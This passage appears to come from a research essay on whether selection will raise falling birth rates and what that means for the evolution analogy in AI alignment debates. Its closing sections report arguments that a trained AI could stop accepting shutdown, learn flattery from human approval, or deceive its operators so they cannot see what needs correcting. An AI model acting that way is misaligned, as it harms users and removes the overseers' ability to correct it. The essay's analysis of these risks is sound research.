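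Collins and Page cite a study of Danes born in 1968–69 that seems to support a fast rebound. The 8.8% with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's children by the end of 1994. They were then only 25 or 26, so the figure partly reflects how early they started having children. Parents can also pass on family size by example.

*The Global Decline in Human Fertility* makes the opposite prediction, that alleles that impair fertility could become more common and keep birth rates low. When women commonly had five to seven children, selection favoured those who conceived easily, and small families relax that selection. The change would probably be slow, because couples who cannot conceive at all still leave fewer descendants. People could still come to want more children while finding it harder to have them.

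### Would the same alleles keep their advantage?

Selection can raise the birth rate for seven generations only if alleles that led to larger families in one generation still do so in the next. Collins and Page acknowledge that the relevant alleles may differ between countries, and cite an analysis of 31,396 people in six countries that found strong interaction between genes and environment. They also note that wealth was associated with larger families before the demographic transition but is now associated with smaller ones, at least among women. Selection would have made an allele that helped people become rich more common before the transition and less common after it.

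Suppose, in the worked example, that the genetic influences on family size have a correlation of 0.8 between one generation and the next, 0.64 across two generations, and so on. Part of every gain would then disappear as conditions change, and the average would level off at about 1.8 children without ever reaching 2.1. For it to reach 2.1, the correlation between one generation and the next would have to be about 0.9.

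Nobody knows the correlation over such a long period, but recent history suggests that it could be lower than 0.9. In a little over a century, rich countries adopted mass schooling and reliable contraception, and women entered paid work in large numbers. Kong and colleagues also expect the selection they observed in Iceland to change in strength, and even direction, in a different social environment.

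A basic wish for children might keep its reproductive advantage more consistently than most traits. Wealth or schooling can lead to more births in one society and fewer in another, but wanting children should lead to more of them wherever people can choose. This is the best reason to expect selection to strengthen the wish eventually, though not where people who want a large family cannot afford one.

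### Culture may move faster

Culture can also cancel the effect of selection on birth rates. In a 2014 model by Kolk and colleagues, people inherit a preference for a certain kind of life from their parents but learn actual lifestyles from others. When a lifestyle with few children appears, everyone it suits adopts it, and the birth rate falls. People who prefer large families then make up a growing share of each generation, and the birth rate recovers. But if new lifestyles with few children keep appearing, the birth rate can stay low indefinitely.

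Collins and Page reply that people are becoming better adapted to modern life. In their view, those who still have large families do so despite contraception, careers and low child mortality, so only a new kind of influence, perhaps virtual reality, could reduce their numbers again.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, they point out that Collins and Page's model implies steadily rising birth rates in countries that have completed the transition, but birth rates in developed countries did not rise steadily over the previous half century.

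Birth rates have also fallen within the groups that have the most children. Arenberg and colleagues examined surveys from 48 countries, most of them poor or middle-income, and compared women born in the early 1950s with women born in the late 1980s. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they examined, defined by region, religion, education and whether the women lived in a town.

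In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. In the worked example, selection raises the birth rate by about 7% in the first generation. A cultural change as large as the American decline would cancel nearly three generations of such increases.

Arenberg and colleagues also show that a population can shrink even if one group has large families and most of its children do the same. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters stay in the high-fertility group. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters on average, and 25% of those daughters join the high-fertility group. That group eventually makes up about three quarters of the population, but the population still falls by about 1.3% per generation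 because too many daughters leave the group.

This argument works better for religions than for genes, because a daughter who leaves a church may pass on none of its teaching, while one who has few children despite her alleles still passes those alleles on to the children she has. Arenberg and colleagues recognise that fixed switching rates do not fit ordinary genetics, and they give other examples in which transmission depends on how common a trait is. Their evidence of falling birth rates within high-fertility groups is a more serious problem for a genetic rebound, because it doesn't depend on how family size passes from parents to children.

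A recovery in the birth rate would not by itself show that selection had strengthened the inherited wish for children, because it could come from religious communities that grow by having large families and keeping their children in the faith. The inherited wish could also be getting stronger while the birth rate falls, if customs discourage births faster than selection encourages them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask many thousands of young adults how many children they want, find the alleles associated with wanting more, and check whether people with those alleles go on to have larger families. They would also have to repeat this in later generations to see whether the same alleles still mattered.

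## What the evidence implies for the evolution analogy in AI risk

The comparison between AI training and human evolution depends on genetic evidence for the claim that selection failed to correct human motives after culture separated them from reproduction. This is true of contraception so far, mainly because selection has had only a few generations to act. Human history is therefore good evidence that behaviour can change faster than a slow process can correct it, but weak evidence about retraining an AI system, which is fast and deliberate.

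### The argument in steps

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that some AI system will become capable in fields far beyond its training, and that its alignment with its makers' aims will fail at the same time. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn" and uses human evolution as the central analogy. Optimising apes for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) "doesn't make the resulting humans optimize mentally for IGF". The argument has five steps:

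1. Selection favoured alleles that raised their carriers' inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced drives that served fitness only indirectly, such as hunger and sexual desire.
3. Culture then expanded human abilities much faster than genes changed.
4. New options, such as condoms, separated what the drives led people to do from what would raise their fitness.
5. Selection did not change the drives quickly enough to bring behaviour back into line.

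If AI training works similarly, it will produce drives that match the developers' aims during training but not once the system has new options.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point about drives in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, and genes could more easily make sweet food pleasant than build in a concept of health. Human desires are therefore "brittle proxies of proxies", which stop serving fitness when people gain intelligence and technology. Other animals have such proxies too. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent.

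The first four steps could be correct whatever geneticists find in ancient DNA. Only the last step is a claim about recent genetic change, and Soares leaves it unstated. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is more explicit. It places the break with genetic fitness well after the start of farming, in a burst of technological change that was much faster than natural selection.

Without the last step, the mismatch would be temporary. Byrnes's (2025) review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes another passage from *AGI Ruin*, which argues that reality corrects wrong beliefs but not a goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in every case tested so far. Human drives, however, are continually tested, because selection acts against those that lead people to have few children, so the dispute is about how quickly selection changes them.

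### Three readings of the genetic evidence

Geneticists have found much clearer evidence of genetic responses to culture in human bodies than in human motives. Selection may not have changed motives, it may have changed them through effects spread across too many alleles for geneticists to detect, or it may only now be starting to act on them.

Selection probably acted on human motives, since even the number of children people want seems to vary genetically. It is more plausible that customs kept reversing the direction of this selection, so that little change built up, than that selection never acted on motives at all. The short list of documented cases, the failure of the candidate-gene studies and the lack of any excess of selected variants among those for mental traits are all consistent with motives being unaffected. But the evidence would look much the same if selection had changed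 motives through thousands of alleles.

Theory favours the view that selection changed motives as well as bodies, but through shifts in many alleles that are each too small to detect easily. The rise in the polygenic score for schooling is a change of this kind, and part of it may reflect a change in patience. Nobody has found a comparable trend for a drive, and the data can be explained without one, but a large one could easily have gone unnoticed. If a score captures a tenth of the genetic influence on a drive, the average genetic disposition could have moved by about 1.6 of its standard deviations in 10,000 years without a statistically significant change in the score. With a heritability of 0.2, the drive itself could have moved by 0.7 standard deviations. An increase of that size would put the average person today above about three quarters of the people alive 10,000 years ago.

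Even a change of that size would have adapted people to life as farmers and herders. The wish for children could still be fairly weak after thousands of years of selection, because it may have had little effect on family size before couples could easily limit births.

The third possibility, that feedback on motives is only now starting, fits the desire for children best. The Icelandic data show selection acting today on alleles linked with behaviour, though its effect so far is small. A recent start is a poor explanation for other motives, because alcohol, stored grain and states have existed for thousands of years, long enough for selection to respond.

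Cannell (2023) suggests in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that people have probably always known some form of contraception. Infanticide is also old and common. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, and 54 of them ended in infanticide. So sexual desire alone may never have determined how many children people raised, and selection could have favoured a wish to keep and care for children long before the pill.

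Each reading may be right for different drives. For changes as old as alcohol and stored food, a diffuse response that studies cannot yet detect seems more likely than no response.

Selection would also lag behind culture if conditions kept changing. In Hayward and Sella's model, a trait's average closes a fixed fraction, V_A / V_S, of its distance from the optimum in each generation. If the optimum moves by a distance k every generation, the average ends up trailing it by

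lag = k × V_S / V_A

If V_A is a fiftieth of V_S, the lag is 50k. Even under constant selection, the population's drives would then always suit the conditions of 50 generations, or about 1,400 years, earlier.

### Contraception, rich food and alcohol

Selection can correct a drive only if people differ genetically in that drive, the pressure stays in one direction for many generations, the side effects are tolerable, and there is no easier way to get the same benefit. The three usual examples meet these conditions to different degrees.

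| Condition | Contraception and the wish for children | Rich food and appetite | Alcohol and its pleasures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic differences in the drive | Probable | Probable | Probable |
| A long push in one direction | No, a few generations at most | No, because shortages long rewarded a large appetite | Possible, for up to 9,000 years |
| Tolerable side effects | Unknown | Doubtful while famine was a danger | Doubtful, if it dulled other rewards |
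| No easier way | No, because alleles for early or careless births can spread instead | No, because the body can change how it stores fat | No, because liver enzymes can make drinking unpleasant |

Soares's most common example is rich food. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but that a small mismatch became a big one once people could make Oreos and Doritos. The example works better for health than for genetic fitness. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* asserts that eating only the tastiest foods makes it harder to find a mate and have children, which is probably true of extreme diets. But most of the heart disease and diabetes that rich food causes comes after people have had their children, so selection against a sweet tooth may be weak. If so, the survival of the sweet tooth is not much evidence that selection failed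 to correct it.

Contraception is a better example because it affects births directly. But the early births in Iceland suggest that a correction of behaviour need not involve the wish for children.

Selection has had the most time to respond to alcohol. If the fast ADH1B allele spread because of drinking, selection reduced drinking but perhaps not the desire to drink. A correction like that can fail when circumstances change. For example, a pill that cleared acetaldehyde from the blood would let carriers enjoy alcohol as much as anyone else.

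### Did culture take off for reasons that AI lacks?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that human abilities grew suddenly, but thinks the cause does not apply to AI. He estimates that a brain updates about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. In other animals, what each brain has learned is lost at death. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of their learning, culture would have gathered information about 100,000 times as fast as genes did. AI developers already put most of their computing power into learning itself, so Pope sees no comparable untapped source of sudden gains for AI systems.

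Pope also argues that someone born today is a fresh copy of the learning system with different training data, not an already trained system in a new environment, because each person learns from birth. To repeat what happened to humans, developers would have to build a learner whose goals were defined without reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the process that built it, and let it run without intervention.

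This argument relies on the genetic claim that evolution changed the brain's architecture very little while culture took off. Small shifts in thousands of alleles do little to weaken that claim, since they can change how patient or sociable people are without changing how a brain learns. But humans did not develop entirely without intervention, because selection continued, very slowly, through differences in how many children people had.

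Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that AIs that help with AI research or seek out their own training data would be doing much the same as people who teach one another. He adds that if people are fresh copies whose goals depend on their training, then an AI's goals will also depend on the details of its training, which he does not find reassuring. He also argues that we would be more confident about AI if civilisation had advanced gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, so the actual history should make us less confident.

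The last point is sound, but it leaves open how much less confident we should be. Pope answers that the human case provides no evidence about AI if it has a cause that AI development lacks. Neither argument depends on whether selection later adjusted human drives.

Kulveit (2023), in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, doubts that anyone knows why humans gained so much from culture. Long before humans existed, animals passed on what they learned in ways that included imitation and parental teaching, so Kulveit finds it odd that no earlier species gained as much. Culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, faster than the genetic one, that led to fire, language and trade. Such a search could begin suddenly, and Kulveit thinks we cannot rule out something similar in AI.

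Kulveit relies on genetic feedback more than Pope or Mowshowitz do. Kulveit argues that about 10,000 generations of genetic evolution in surroundings shaped by culture have hidden much of the evidence about how culture began. Children today are unusually good at learning from others, but that could as easily be a result of culture as its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are loyal and harmless compared with wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors were unusually loyal wolves. The comparisons with apes and archaic humans support this caution because they show inherited differences in social learning but not what produced them.

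Any animal's drives can mislead it when its surroundings change, as with the beavers and the silent leaks. Kulveit therefore draws too sharp a contrast in saying that evolution kept brains "mostly aligned for all other species except humans". Humans differ mainly in how much of the change they cause themselves.

### Are people misaligned with evolution at all?

Byrnes also discusses Kaj Sotala's argument that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not what selection optimises for. For example, selection favoured dark peppered moths in sooty English cities and light ones once the air cleared, so the fitter colour changed with the environment. On this view, selection gave people separate desires for sex, for children and for looking after them, and people still act on all of them. Falling birth rates then reflect a changed balance between these old desires,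 and the human case is mild evidence that motives persist as abilities grow.

The evidence on immune alleles supports part of this, since selection on several of them reversed within a few thousand years. Critics answer that the moths' colour changed for a constant reason, survival and reproduction. They add that nobody claims people have lost their old drives. They worry that the same drives now have different consequences, and that an AI system could likewise keep its drive from training and do something disastrous with it. Sotala accepts this, but thinks it does not follow that an AI's behaviour would become unrecognisable.

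Sotala's position relies on human drives having stayed much the same. The evidence is consistent with that, but also with changes of half a standard deviation or more. Such changes would not weaken the argument much, as long as they altered the strength of the old desires without replacing them.

Cannell goes further than Sotala and argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans. A comment on Kulveit's post supports this view by comparing the world's roughly 8 billion people with its chimpanzees, which number at most 300,000. Another comment objects that selection acts on genes, not species. The objection is right about whether selection corrects drives. Human numbers grew because of farming and medicine, and a population can grow even when the people who most want children gain no reproductive advantage over the rest.

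*Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, also by Soares, separates two claims that this dispute often conflates. The first is that people do not literally try to maximise their genetic fitness. Parents love their children, but few would stop loving a child who somehow no longer had a genome. The second, which Soares admits is more controversial, is that an AI which valued goodness only as people value genetic fitness would create a future with little good in it. Genetic evidence that people are becoming keener on children would not affect either claim.

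Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev in place of evolution. Ev gives humans their drives, leaves them alone for 100,000 years, and returns to find video games, Ozempic and contraception. Ev stands for the programmers of an AI that can keep learning and inventing by itself. Byrnes thinks Ev would clearly be surprised, but doesn't ask whether Ev would be pleased, because that is up to the storyteller.

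Byrnes deliberately leaves out genetic feedback by assuming that 5,000 generations, or about 140,000 years, are too few for much evolution. At the earlier example's rate of 0.001 standard deviations per generation, a trait would move five standard deviations in that time, or one if selection reversed direction in 40% of generations. The assumption is therefore poor biology, but it suits a story about developers who stop training a system and let it run.

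The main posts in this debate date from 2022 to 2025, and the ancient-DNA results that Akbari and colleagues published in 2026 would change few of the posts' arguments. The results are relevant mostly to Yudkowsky's claim about timing, and even there they barely address the wish for children.

### Retraining compared with selection

AI training and natural selection have a similar mathematical form. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under some assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI systems, adjusts each of a system's parameters in the same way:

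change in a trait = V_A × gradient of fitness

change in a parameter = learning rate × gradient of the training score

The additive genetic variance, V_A, has the same role as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Developers choose the learning rate, the score and the examples, but selection is limited to existing genetic variation, and its only score is the number of surviving descendants.

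Developers can also correct a system far more often than selection acts on humans, which is about once every 28 years. They can make thousands of adjustments, test the result and return to an earlier version. Selective breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection, because breeders also choose for behaviour they can see. Belyaev's foxes became tame within decades, while natural selection might need far longer to change a human drive as much.

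Carlsmith also argues, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that selection could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. An AI system that has learned from human writing, by contrast, may understand honesty early on, so training could attach a motive to that concept. This objection applies to the second step of the argument and would matter even if selection had never corrected anything.

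Defenders of the analogy accept that training is different. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimates that selection could add only a handful of bits of information per generation and had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters for every batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares do not find this reassuring. They argue that a small genome favours simple solutions, and that it was simpler to make people who really cared about their friends than to encode a complete guide to faking it, but that gradient descent has room for such a guide. This may be a good reason to worry about AI, but it rests on a difference from human evolution, so the human case does not support it.

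Soares concedes that developers, who can foresee problems and adjust their training, "have a better chance than natural selection did", but expects the corrections to be shallow. Training might teach a system to let its operators shut it down, but the system could lose that habit once it understands that it can achieve more by staying on. Alcohol is a useful parallel because a process that rewards better behaviour can change whatever is easiest to change and leave the desire unchanged.

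Byrnes takes the difference in supervision most seriously. Ev was absent for 100,000 years, but developers can keep watching their systems. Byrnes argues that testing before release cannot give much confidence, because a system that keeps inventing things will face choices that no test included. Supervision during use could help more, but Byrnes doubts that people will stay closely involved as AIs become able to work alone. The formula for the lag applies here too, so developers can keep up if each round of retraining corrects more than the system's situation has changed since the last one.

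Developers also have to notice that something is wrong, and here natural selection had an advantage, because it acted on how many descendants organisms actually had, which they could not fake. Developers reward what they observe, so a system can learn to produce what they want to see. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of chatbots that learned to flatter because people approved of flattering answers during training. Retraining more often with the same kind of approval would strengthen that habit. Soares also expects a capable system to deceive its operators when deception is useful. If it did, they could no longer tell from its observed behaviour what needed correcting.
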